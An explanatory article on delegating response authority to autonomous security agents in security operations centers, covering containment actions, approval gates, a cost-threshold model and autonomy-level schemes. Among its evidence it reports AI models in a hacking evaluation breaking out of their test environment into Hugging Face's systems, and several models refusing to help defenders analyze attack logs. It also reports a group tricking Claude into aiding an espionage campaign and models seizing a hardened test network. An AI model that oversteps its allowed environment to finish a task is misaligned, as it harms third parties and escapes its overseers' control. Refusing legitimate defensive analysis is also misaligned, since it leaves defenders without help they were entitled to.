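# How Much Response Authority to Delegate to Autonomous Security Agents

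## Response actions and who may order them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. A response action is a change made in responding to an attack, such as cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an account. Response authority is permission to carry out such an action.

Antivirus programs already quarantine malware without human approval, and few people object. Letting a program disconnect the database behind a company's online shop is a harder case, because a mistake can stop the business. A false containment is a response action against a user or system that no attacker had compromised. Having a person check first reduces false containments, but it gives real attackers more time to work. How much authority to delegate depends on how the harm from false containments compares with the harm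 from delay, which varies by action.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose someone in an accounts department opens a spreadsheet from an email, and the spreadsheet starts a script that reads the passwords saved on the laptop and contacts an unfamiliar server. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors activity on the computer, raises an alert when that activity looks like an attack, and can also take action on the computer. ("Endpoint" covers laptops, phones, servers and virtual machines.) The alert usually goes on to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which gathers logs from across the organization and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity.

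Someone now has to find out whether the alert is real, and most alerts are not. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, along with studies that put the share of false alarms as high as 99%. For the accounts laptop, an analyst would check whether other computers had contacted the same server and whether the employee's account had signed in from somewhere odd. These checks require moving between tools. *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) quotes an industry survey in which the average team managed 10.9 separate consoles.

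Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software automates the routine parts of this work. It uses playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of steps that run the same way each time their conditions are met. For example, Palo Alto Networks' published *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* playbook takes a computer's name or address and sends an isolation command to Microsoft's EDR product. A longer playbook might first look up the unfamiliar server in a list of known bad addresses and open a ticket.

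A fixed sequence works poorly against an attack its writer did not foresee, which is one reason for interest in agents that use a large language model to choose steps and carry them out through tools. Given the accounts laptop, an agent might read the script, work out that it steals passwords, search the sign-in logs for their use, and then propose isolating the laptop or, if it has the authority, order the isolation itself. Many existing systems have much less autonomy. Mohsin and colleagues built an "AI-Avatar", a fine-tuned language model that helps analysts with detection, triage and response in a simulated SOC, and present it as an assistant. The isolation command has the same effect on the laptop whether an analyst, a playbook or an agent sends it. An organization can thus let an agent investigate widely without giving it any authority to act.

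Even when an attack is certainly real, it is not always obvious whether to stop it at once. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the standard American guide to incident response, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises responders to balance quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker for longer, and warns that an attacker left in place may gain more access or compromise other systems. The SOC would probably isolate the laptop at once. Staff would then remove the malware and change the stolen passwords. To recover the laptop, they would restore it from a clean backup and check it for traces of the attacker before reconnecting it to the network.

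### The common response actions

Most of what a SOC does to contain an attack comes down to a short list.

- Blocking an address stops traffic to or from an internet address or domain that the attacker uses.
- Endpoint isolation cuts one computer off from the network while keeping its link to the security tool, so that staff can continue to investigate it and later release it.
- Disabling an account stops anyone, the attacker or the owner, from signing in with it.
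- Revoking sessions makes everyone who is signed in to an account sign in again.
- Killing a process stops a program that is running.
- Quarantining a file stops it and locks it away on the computer where the security tool found it.
- Purging mail deletes a malicious message from mailboxes, including those of people who have not opened it yet.
- Changing a firewall rule alters which traffic may pass between parts of a network, and one rule may affect a single machine or a whole site.

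Some of these actions do less than their names suggest. Microsoft 365 keeps people signed in with an access token, which opens the mailbox, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a countermeasure description from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says administrators can revoke the refresh token but not the access token, which lasts an hour by default. An intruder may therefore go on reading mail for most of that hour after the SOC revokes the refresh token. Before killing a process, responders should copy the system or the contents of its memory, according to CISA's *Identify and Terminate Suspicious Processes* (2025), which also warns that killing a legitimate process can break the application that relies on it.

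Other actions affect more than their names suggest. An action's blast radius is how many people, systems or business functions it would harm if it were wrong, and it depends heavily on the target. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that hosts Hyper-V virtual machines blocks network traffic to all of them, so an operator who means to isolate one computer may disconnect dozens. This is presumably why CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) has responders establish what a machine does and who uses it before isolating it. Disconnecting an entire organization from the internet has the largest blast radius, and CISA's *Disconnect Internet-facing Boundary Controllers* (2025) urges "extreme caution" with it.

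Whether staff can undo an action faster than its damage spreads matters as much as the action's reach. Isolation is usually easy to undo, since an administrator can release a computer with a button. But Microsoft notes that computers that connect to the internet through a web proxy may fail to recover from full isolation, and it supplies a script for releasing machines that have stopped responding.

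### Approval, supervision and audit

A person can be involved before, during or after an action. With approval, the action waits at an approval gate until someone allows it, and the time between the proposal and the decision is called the approval delay. With supervision, the software acts immediately, and a person who is watching can stop or reverse the action while it is in force. With audit, people later read the record of what the software did and, if they dislike it, change its rules or withdraw its authority. Autonomy-level schemes grade systems along this range, from L0 (a person does everything) to L4 (people only audit afterward).

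Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a playbook with a setting that determines whether it isolates a computer automatically or only after an administrator agrees. Supervision requires more than a setting, because someone must be able to see the action and reverse it in time. When Microsoft's security software isolates a workstation automatically, the isolation has a time limit and staff can lift it sooner. Auditing these actions depends on a reliable log. Microsoft's product lists each isolation with its time, the user who ordered it and whether it succeeded. Nelson and colleagues want organizations to protect the integrity of such records, which an intruder might want to alter.

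An organization also has to decide in advance who holds which authority. Nelson and colleagues place this in the incident response policy, which should state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep high-impact decisions, such as shutting down a critical service. If an outside company runs the SOC, the contract should state whether it may take a service offline on its own judgment.

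The NIST guide recommends that organizations let human responders choose and carry out containment themselves, instead of or alongside automated measures. It lists configuring tools to contain some incidents automatically, for example by moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, as a consideration, a weaker category for things an organization should think about rather than things it should do. An organization that automates containment needs a pre-approved action set, which is a written list of actions that may run without case-by-case approval, within stated limits.

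The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake normal behavior for an attack and disrupt services by responding to it. The agency considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team.

### When acting first beats waiting

The simple model below illustrates how certain a detection must be before software should act on it without approval. The model is this reference's own, and its dollar figures are invented.

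Let q be the chance that the detection is correct. Let D be the extra damage a real attacker does during the approval delay, and W the harm done by a wrong action. Approvers miss some mistakes, so let h be the share of wrong actions an approver would stop. Assume the approver never blocks a correct action.

If the software acts at once, the expected loss is the cost of its mistakes, (1 − q) × W. If it waits, the organization loses q × D to the delay, plus (1 − q) × (1 − h) × W from the mistakes that the approver lets through. Acting without approval is better when

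q × D > (1 − q) × h × W

The left side is the damage that speed prevents and the right side is the damage that the approver prevents. Solving for q gives the threshold above which the software should act alone:

q* = hW / (hW + D)

For the accounts laptop, a wrongful isolation costs a few hours of one person's work, say W = $500. Waiting gives the attacker time to use the stolen passwords on other machines, at a cost of, say, D = $20,000. With a perfect approver (h = 1), the threshold is 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. At that level of confidence, the software would isolate roughly 40 innocent laptops for every compromised one. Those 40 mistakes would cost $20,000 in total, the same as one delay.

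Alerts may not meet even this low threshold. If 80% of alerts are false, a figure that Mohsin and colleagues also give as an upper estimate, the average alert has a q of 20%, well above the threshold. If 99% are false, q is 1%, and even an action on a laptop should wait for a person's approval. These are averages, and some types of alert are far more reliable than others. One way to measure q for each type is shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data and records what it would have done without acting. Badlani and Bansal recommend comparing those records with the team's own decisions and granting authority only for the alert types on which the system has proved accurate.

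Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a production database server halts sales and costs W = $400,000, while delay in a real attack costs D = $200,000. With h = 1, the threshold is 400,000 / 600,000, or about 67%. Delay costs ten times as much as it does for the laptop, but a wrong disconnection costs 800 times as much, so the software needs far better evidence before disconnecting the server.

If the approver catches only half of the wrong actions (h = 0.5), the database threshold falls to 50%. A worse approver therefore strengthens the case for letting the software act alone. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything has an h of zero and adds only delay, which is a realistic possibility given how many alerts analysts ignore. Improving the approval process may be a better remedy than delegating. If damage builds up evenly over time, halving the approval delay halves D to $100,000, and with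 a perfect approver the threshold rises to 80%. A SOC that can get a competent answer in minutes has less reason to delegate. These figures assume that approvers never block a right action, but real ones sometimes will, which lowers the threshold.

The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for rare catastrophes. A W of $400,000 could mean a loss of $400,000 every time, or about $50,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $35 million in the other. The threshold is the same for both, but a company that could not survive a $35 million loss should treat them very differently.

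It also doesn't account for many wrong actions at once, because it prices each isolation separately, as though mistakes were independent. One faulty detection rule can isolate 5,000 laptops in the same minute. The total cost will then exceed 5,000 times $500, because employees can't cover for one another and the help desk may be offline too. A human approver would probably become suspicious within the first dozen requests, but software needs an explicit limit on how many actions it may take in a given period.

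Treating q as a fixed property of the detector ignores an attacker's ability to influence it, and this omission is the hardest to repair. Locking people out of their accounts is itself a form of attack. MITRE's widely used catalog of attackers' methods lists it as *Account Access Removal* and records that the malware LockerGoga changed passwords and logged users off. An attacker who learns which behavior makes a SOC's software disable an account can get a similar result without such malware, by staging that behavior on the accounts of people the business needs. Better detection offers only partial protection, because the software may correctly detect an attack on those accounts and still do what the attacker wants by disabling them.

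## The argument that attacks now move too fast for human approval

Many people in the security industry think that waiting for approval has become too dangerous, because intrusions that once took hours now take minutes or seconds. When the security company CrowdStrike (2026) released its *Global Threat Report* in February, Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, said, "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." Google Cloud (2026) calls "traditional, human-speed triage" obsolete. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) wants to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can "detect and remediate threats at machine speed".

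Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Attackers take the important steps of an intrusion within seconds or minutes.
2. Getting a person's approval takes longer.
3. Serious harm happens in between.
4. Nothing else closes the gap.
5. So some defensive actions must run without approval.

The conclusion is modest, since an antivirus program that quarantines a file already satisfies it. The dispute is instead about how often all four premises hold in the same intrusion, and which actions the argument then covers.

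### How quickly intruders spread

CrowdStrike measures speed by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move to another system after first gaining access. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls that a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of gaining access.

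If a person needs ten minutes to decide on a response, 29 minutes is enough time and 27 seconds is far too little, so it matters a great deal which figure an organization plans around. The 27-second case is the fastest CrowdStrike has ever observed, so it shows that attacks can move that quickly but is poor evidence of how quickly they usually do.

Breakout time also doesn't cover attacks that never spread to a second computer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August, describes a criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group used voice phishing, in which a caller poses as IT staff and talks an employee into granting access, and then took the data from online applications. Endpoint isolation would have done little to stop the theft, so the SOC would have had to disable the account or revoke its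 sessions.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in, and then hand their access to a second group that carries out the ransomware attack or other high-impact operation. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the drop reflects a change in the order of the work, because the people who break in now often install the second group's malware during the initial infection. The second group may not start work until much later. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

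The hand-off figure does matter for how a SOC ranks its alerts. After a minor malware alert, a SOC used to have hours before more dangerous attackers arrived, but it can no longer count on that. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority and cleaning up before anyone starts working by hand inside the network. A SOC can do this with or without approval gates.

Many other intrusions are slow. Mandiant reported that median dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities.

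CrowdStrike and Google both sell automated defense. CrowdStrike's announcement of the 27-second record ends with a description of its platform's "automated protection and remediation". The companies decide which cases to count and which to put in the headline, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong. Kutscher's summary is more credible because it includes findings that don't help sell automated defense, such as the judgment that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. In Mandiant's experience, most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

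### Intrusions carried out by AI

An attacker who hands the work to AI no longer has to stop to read results or sleep, so attacks may soon be faster than the 2025 figures. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early case, disclosed that November. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's model, Claude, into treating the work as defensive security testing and used it to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90%.

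The percentage of an operation that is automated measures how much work AI does, but the speed argument depends on the time between first access and harm. An operation that is 90% automated can still wait overnight for the person who does the rest. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to accelerate "machine-speed" defense, but it describes AI as now able to run much of an intrusion while humans intervene at critical decision points. Attackers who work this way also have to wait for human decisions.

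In July 2026, an intrusion occurred without an attacker directing it. OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with the usual safeguards switched off. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) reports that the models went beyond their intended test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform AI researchers use to share their work, in an effort to complete the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relays OpenAI's account that its own security team noticed the anomalous activity and that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped it on their side. OpenAI credits people and software together, so its account doesn't establish whether people alone would have been too slow.

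In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro recounts that several leading AI models refused to help the defenders analyze the attack logs, because the models' safety filters could not distinguish studying an attack from taking part in one. The defenders switched to a less restricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An organization that plans to depend on a language-model agent during an attack should find out beforehand whether the model will refuse the work.

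The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most systematic test. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and told OpenAI's models to take administrative control of the network's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of those runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

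Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the test network had automated endpoint protection but no SOC and no incident response by people or by AI. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The test's timings count somewhat against the argument. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A SOC that needed an hour for each decision would have had time to intervene if it had noticed the attack, though the test did not measure detection. But GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as its successor's, so defenders should not assume that attacks of this kind will keep taking most of a day. Cost may matter sooner than speed. At a median of $168 a run, an attacker could afford to try many networks at once,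 or the same network many times, and the number of attacks could then strain human approvers more than the speed of any one attack.

### Detection, approval and execution

How much approval matters in a given attack depends on two other delays. Detection delay runs from the attacker's first access to the alert that leads to a proposed action. Execution time runs from the order to its effect. The defender contains the attack before the attacker's next important step if

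detection delay + approval delay + execution time < time to that step

Removing human approval changes the outcome only when waiting for it would make the defender too late. Suppose detection takes 5 minutes, approval takes 15 and execution takes 1. The defender then contains the attack at minute 21 with approval and at minute 6 without it, so removing approval can prevent only the steps the attacker would take between those two times.

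The table applies this to several attacks. The attackers' times come from CrowdStrike. Of the defenders' delays, the 14 days is Mandiant's median dwell time and the rest are invented.

| Case | Attacker's next step | Detection | Approval | Execution | Contained with approval | Contained without | Does removing approval prevent the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout, analyst on duty | 29 min | 5 min | 15 min | 1 min | 21 min | 6 min | No, both are in time |
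| Average breakout, analyst asleep | 29 min | 5 min | 60 min | 1 min | 66 min | 6 min | Yes |
| Data theft that starts early | 4 min | 5 min | 15 min | 1 min | 21 min | 6 min | No, both are late |
| Fastest breakout, near-instant detection | 27 sec | 10 sec | 15 min | 5 sec | 15 min 15 sec | 15 sec | Yes |
| Intruder unnoticed for two weeks | 29 min | 14 days | 15 min | 1 min | 14 days 16 min | 14 days 1 min | No, both are late |

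A response that comes too late to stop one step of an attack can still limit the damage. An intruder who starts copying data at minute 4 may need hours to finish, and stopping the copying at minute 6 instead of minute 21 could save most of the data. When an intruder has been inside for two weeks, 15 minutes will rarely matter, unless the intruder has waited quietly and now begins to encrypt files. Software that acts at once on an alert about the encryption may then save a good deal, even though everyone missed the original break-in.

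An organization cannot work out from an average breakout time how many intrusions fall inside its own window. If ten intrusions would all break out at minute 29 if not contained, a SOC with the delays above contains every one in time, with or without approval. If five would break out at minute 10 and five at minute 48, the average is still 29 minutes, but removing approval prevents the five breakouts at minute 10.

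Execution can also be the slow step. Microsoft 365 access tokens, for example, can keep working for up to an hour after a revocation. If detection takes 5 minutes and approval takes 15, an intruder may keep access for up to 80 minutes, or 65 without the approval step. A group that steals data within five minutes would finish before losing access in either case.

CISA has published response times from a test of human defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes the exercise, in which the agency's red team (staff who imitate attackers) broke into two organizations that had asked for the test. At a water utility, SOC staff investigated the alerts and quarantined the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. All three times were shorter than the 29-minute average breakout, although none was close to 27 seconds. Three workstations in one exercise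 are thin evidence, but they show that human judgment need not take an hour.

At the other organization, a government body, nobody responded. Its SOC received low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion, but they were lost among thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that defenders investigating one server could not work out who owned it or what it did, and closed the alert as a false positive. Removing an approval gate would not have helped, because nobody had proposed an action to approve. Software with permission to act on every alert of that severity would have caught the red team but also acted on many false alarms. The utility's SOC worked from an alert rated medium, so a rule that let software act alone only on severe alerts would have missed the intrusion there too.

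Automation can help with such a high volume without any authority to act. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team uses AI to sort more than 14 million leads a day, and human hunters then judge which ones deserve investigation. They send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. People could not sort that many leads by hand, but they can still judge the results once the software has sorted them.

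### Defenses that act before any response

The premise that nothing else closes the gap is the weakest of the four. The red team eventually took over the Windows domain, the system that controls accounts and computers, at both of CISA's organizations. At the utility, the SOC shut down the original break-in, and the utility's contacts then provided the team with a computer to continue from. The team took over the domain from there, using a password stored in readable text in a configuration file. Removing that password beforehand would have done more to stop the team than making the SOC ten minutes faster.

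Strong authentication can keep attackers out of a system even when detection fails. In an earlier exercise reported by CISA (2023), a red team compromised a large organization's domain controller and moved between its sites undetected. Multifactor authentication prompts still kept the team out of one of the sensitive business systems it was targeting.

Network segmentation divides a network so that a computer in one part cannot freely reach the others, which can block attackers and make them easier to see. The red team had to go through a single gateway machine to get from the utility's office systems toward its operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or run physical processes. Defenders spotted the team there and isolated the machine. Kutscher recommends similar barriers around the systems that criminals most want, including backups that do not depend on the main corporate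 domain and strict limits on who can reach virtualization platforms.

Advocates of more autonomy are right that prevention has limits. Voice phishing often gets around multifactor authentication, and CrowdStrike counted twice as many voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Zero Energy had separate domains for its corporate, management and research systems and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, but the two newest models got past these defenses in every run they completed.

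However, they needed hours to do it. Barriers that fail to stop an attacker may still delay the attacker's next step, perhaps long enough for a person to decide how to respond. It is unclear how much of the 15.4 hours was due to Zero Energy's defenses, because AISI did not run the same models on an unprotected copy of the network. Still, segmentation and authentication probably reduce the number of intrusions that require an instant response. Some will remain, and a company with no analysts on duty overnight has good reason to let software isolate a laptop during those hours without waiting for approval.

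### Containment, deletion and recovery

The speed argument supports autonomy only for actions that lose their value within minutes. Isolating a computer is one, because the attacker may be about to move to another. Once it is off the network, delay does much less harm, and a person can take an hour to decide whether to wipe it. In the threshold model, if waiting costs $200 after isolation and a wrongful wipe destroys $5,000 of work, software would need to be about 96% certain before wiping the laptop without approval, compared with 2.4% for isolating it.

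Aubley's phrase "detect and remediate" covers both reversible and irreversible actions, but the evidence about speed does not justify skipping human approval for the irreversible ones. For example, if a message flagged as malicious is in 3,000 mailboxes and people are opening it, quarantining it protects them as quickly as deleting it, and staff can restore it if it turns out to be a legitimate payroll notice.

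Speed helps recovery even less. Software that restores a server before anyone knows how the attacker got in may also restore the weakness, such as the utility's readable password. An agent with standing permission to delete and restore systems would also be a valuable target. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now go after backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage so that victims have to pay or rebuild.

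Some who accept that attacks have become very fast draw cautious conclusions. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, wants security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery "before machine-speed decisions outpace human control", including decisions made by defensive systems. ASD expects AI agents to strengthen defenders considerably but still recommends human approval for high-impact actions. Werner, who believes attacks without a human operator already happen, insists that organizations remain responsible for what their autonomous tools do. In Werner's example, a bank whose fraud detector froze every customer's account overnight could not excuse itself by blaming the algorithm.

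## The five-level autonomy model for security operations centers

A SOC that lets software isolate laptops on its own at night but requires human approval during the day needs a way to describe how much autonomy it has granted. Mohsin and colleagues propose a five-level scale and illustrate each level with tools that SOCs already use.

- At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. They read raw logs in the SIEM, match them against firewall events, and block addresses or isolate computers one at a time.
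- At Level 1, software advises. For example, a SIEM uses machine learning to score alerts by severity, and analysts decide whether to follow its suggestions, such as resetting a password or quarantining a file.
- At Level 2, software acts with approval. A SOAR platform starts an isolation playbook when it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts.
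- At Level 3, software carries out defined tasks alone. It removes phishing emails from mailboxes, blocks malicious addresses and isolates compromised computers. Analysts review its work periodically and step in when it flags something uncertain or new.
- At Level 4, software runs most of the SOC. It hunts for threats, contains ransomware, starts recovery, writes the incident report and updates its own detection models, while analysts audit its decisions from time to time.

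The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most, because that is where the software no longer needs human approval to act. The Level 2 example makes this boundary unclear. If the platform waits for approval only before acting on critical servers and privileged accounts, it presumably isolates ordinary laptops without approval, which is also an example of Level 3. A manager who hears that a product runs at Level 2 still doesn't know whether it can isolate an employee's laptop by itself.

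### Where the levels come from

Mohsin and colleagues adapted their scale from the best-known autonomy levels, those for cars. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car may operate at different levels on the same trip. It also describes the role the designers expect a person to play, whether or not the person plays it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and by the same logic, a SOC whose analysts click "approve" on everything is still at Level 2.

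The comparison with driving is imperfect. SAE's levels leave out automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't take over the driving. Software that isolates a laptop within seconds and then hands the case to an analyst is arguably more like emergency braking than like a self-driving car.

The standard and the security model also differ in purpose. An earlier edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), aims to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". It describes what a feature does without prescribing how much automation a car should have. Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy suits a task, and a formula needs much more evidence than a set of definitions does.

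*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent that investigates alerts alone but needs permission to isolate anything would score high on the first two functions and low on the last, a difference that a single level for the whole agent hides. Mohsin and colleagues don't cite this model, but they draw on it indirectly through Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 work on levels of automation in SOCs.

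### The formulas

Mohsin and colleagues give autonomy, A, a value between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the software, each scored from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is itself a weighted sum:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

E is how well the software explains itself, P is its past performance and U is its uncertainty. The three α weights add up to 1. Human involvement, H, is whatever autonomy leaves over:

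H = 1 − A

Suppose an agent wants to isolate a file server. It explains itself moderately well (E = 0.5), has a fairly good record (P = 0.7) and is somewhat uncertain (U = 0.4). With equal weights, T is the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Let C = 0.6 and R = 0.9, and set both λ weights to 0.5. Then

A = 1 − (0.3 + 0.45) × 0.4 = 0.70

and H = 0.30. The published range for Level 3 is about 0.7 to 0.8, so the agent may isolate the server without approval. That is a surprising answer for an action with a risk score of 0.9, and it conflicts with the paper's own Level 2 example, in which software waits before isolating a critical server.

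If trust is perfect, A equals 1 however great the risk. But T measures confidence, which can be misplaced, so perfect trust does not mean that the software never errs and needs no approval. Risk also has little effect on A when trust is high but imperfect. With T = 0.9, equal λ weights, and complexity and risk both at their maximum, A is 0.9, which is Level 4. At that degree of trust, raising risk from zero to its maximum lowers A by only 0.05. In the threshold model described earlier, by contrast, the certainty that software needs before acting alone approaches 100% as the harm from a wrong action grows.

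Because trust is a weighted sum, good explanations can also make up for a bad record. If uncertainty is the same, an agent with perfect explanations (E = 1) but poor past performance (P = 0.2) has the same T of 0.6 as the agent above, and so gets the same authority over the file server.

At the other extreme, the formula can produce values outside its own range. Mohsin and colleagues allow the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to take any value from 0 to 1 and don't require them to sum to 1. A falls to −1 when both weights are 1, complexity and risk are at their maximum, and trust is zero. Requiring the weights to total no more than 1 would fix this, but someone would still have to choose them. Raising both from 0.5 to 1 in the file-server example lowers A from 0.70 to 0.40, which falls in both Level 1 (0.2 to 0.4) and Level 2 (0.4 to 0.6).

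Other values of A belong to no level. Level 0 is about 0 and Level 4 runs from 0.9 to 1.0, so there are gaps between 0 and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.8 and 0.9. If the file server's risk rises from 0.9 to 1, A falls to 0.68, which is in the middle gap. That gap is the worst of the three because it separates software that waits for approval from software that doesn't.

The most serious omission is reversibility. Quarantining an email and deleting it could get the same scores, although staff can undo only the quarantine. An organization could count irreversibility as part of R, but the formula doesn't require this. The formula also has no input for the risk of waiting. A risky action can be worth taking immediately if delay is riskier, but a higher R always lowers A unless trust is perfect or risk has no weight.

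Setting autonomy by a task's complexity can also restrict work that carries little risk. Mohsin and colleagues suggest an autonomy of 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet) and 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking a known malicious address. But an agent with read-only access can investigate a zero-day exploit without breaking anything, while a wrong block can cut off a supplier. It makes sense for people to check the agent's conclusions about a difficult attack and restrict how it acts on them, but the difficulty is a much weaker reason to restrict its investigation.

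The formulas capture sensible tendencies, since more trust should usually bring more autonomy and more risk should usually bring less. But these tendencies don't justify the particular numbers. Mohsin and colleagues don't fit the weights to data, and their case study reports no scores for complexity, risk or trust.

### The simulated port

For the case study, the team put its AI-Avatar, CyberAlly, into the SOC of a simulated seaport with 55 virtual machines. CyberAlly combined an OpenAI model with a security knowledge base and a map of the network, and the team had trained it on two years of simulated incidents. Attackers tried to falsify sensor readings of the shipping channel's depth, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with the autonomous trains that bring material to the port. Human defenders worked with CyberAlly through a chat channel.

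CyberAlly began at Level 1, with analysts checking everything it flagged. As they came to trust it, they let it work at Level 2, and at Level 3 for some low-risk tasks. It isolated computers and blocked addresses through the SOAR platform, and analysts reversed some mistaken blocks. In the train scenario, it alerted engineers and isolated industrial controllers before suggesting a wider inspection. Isolating those controllers on a real railway would be hard to classify as a low-risk task.

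Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time fell from 3 hours to 1 hour, and mean time to respond fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes. But they did not compare autonomy levels. The levels changed while the analysts were gaining experience and the attacks were changing, so we can't tell from the results whether Level 3 improved on Level 2, or by how much.

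Most of the gains probably had little to do with authority. Sorting alerts and correlating logs require no permission to change anything. Response time could depend on authority, but removing a 15-minute approval would explain only a small part of the six-and-a-half-hour reduction. A better test would run the same attacks against similar teams, keep CyberAlly at a different autonomy level for each, and measure the damage from attackers and the number of false containments.

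Other research doesn't seem to fill the gap. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that research does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

### The same number in other schemes

Other organizations have published scales with different numbers of levels. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches six levels for AI agents of every kind, as a draft for discussion. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The research firm Gartner (2026) recommends four levels for business agents: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. *AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* (2026), from the security services company Security Risk Advisors (SRA), has six levels for SOCs.

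| What the software may do | Mohsin and colleagues | Reavis | Gartner | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend an action that a person carries out | Level 1 | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Carry out an action after a person approves it | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Carry out a whole plan after a person approves the plan | No separate level | Level 2 | No separate level | No separate level |
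| Act alone within set limits | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Level 4 is the most dangerous level to leave undefined. In SRA's scheme, a person gives final approval to every remediation at Level 4, whereas in the model by Mohsin and colleagues, Level 4 software contains ransomware and begins recovery without human approval. A company that authorized "Level 4" based on SRA's description but configured a product according to the other model would remove the approval step it meant to keep.

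Some of the mismatch comes from what each scheme treats as a separate level. SRA assigns Level 3 to software that can close false positives on its own but cannot take actions that might affect the business. Mohsin and colleagues mention software that dismisses false positives under Levels 2 and 3, but don't give it its own level. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but closing one by mistake leaves an attacker undisturbed, as happened when people closed an alert about CISA's red team.

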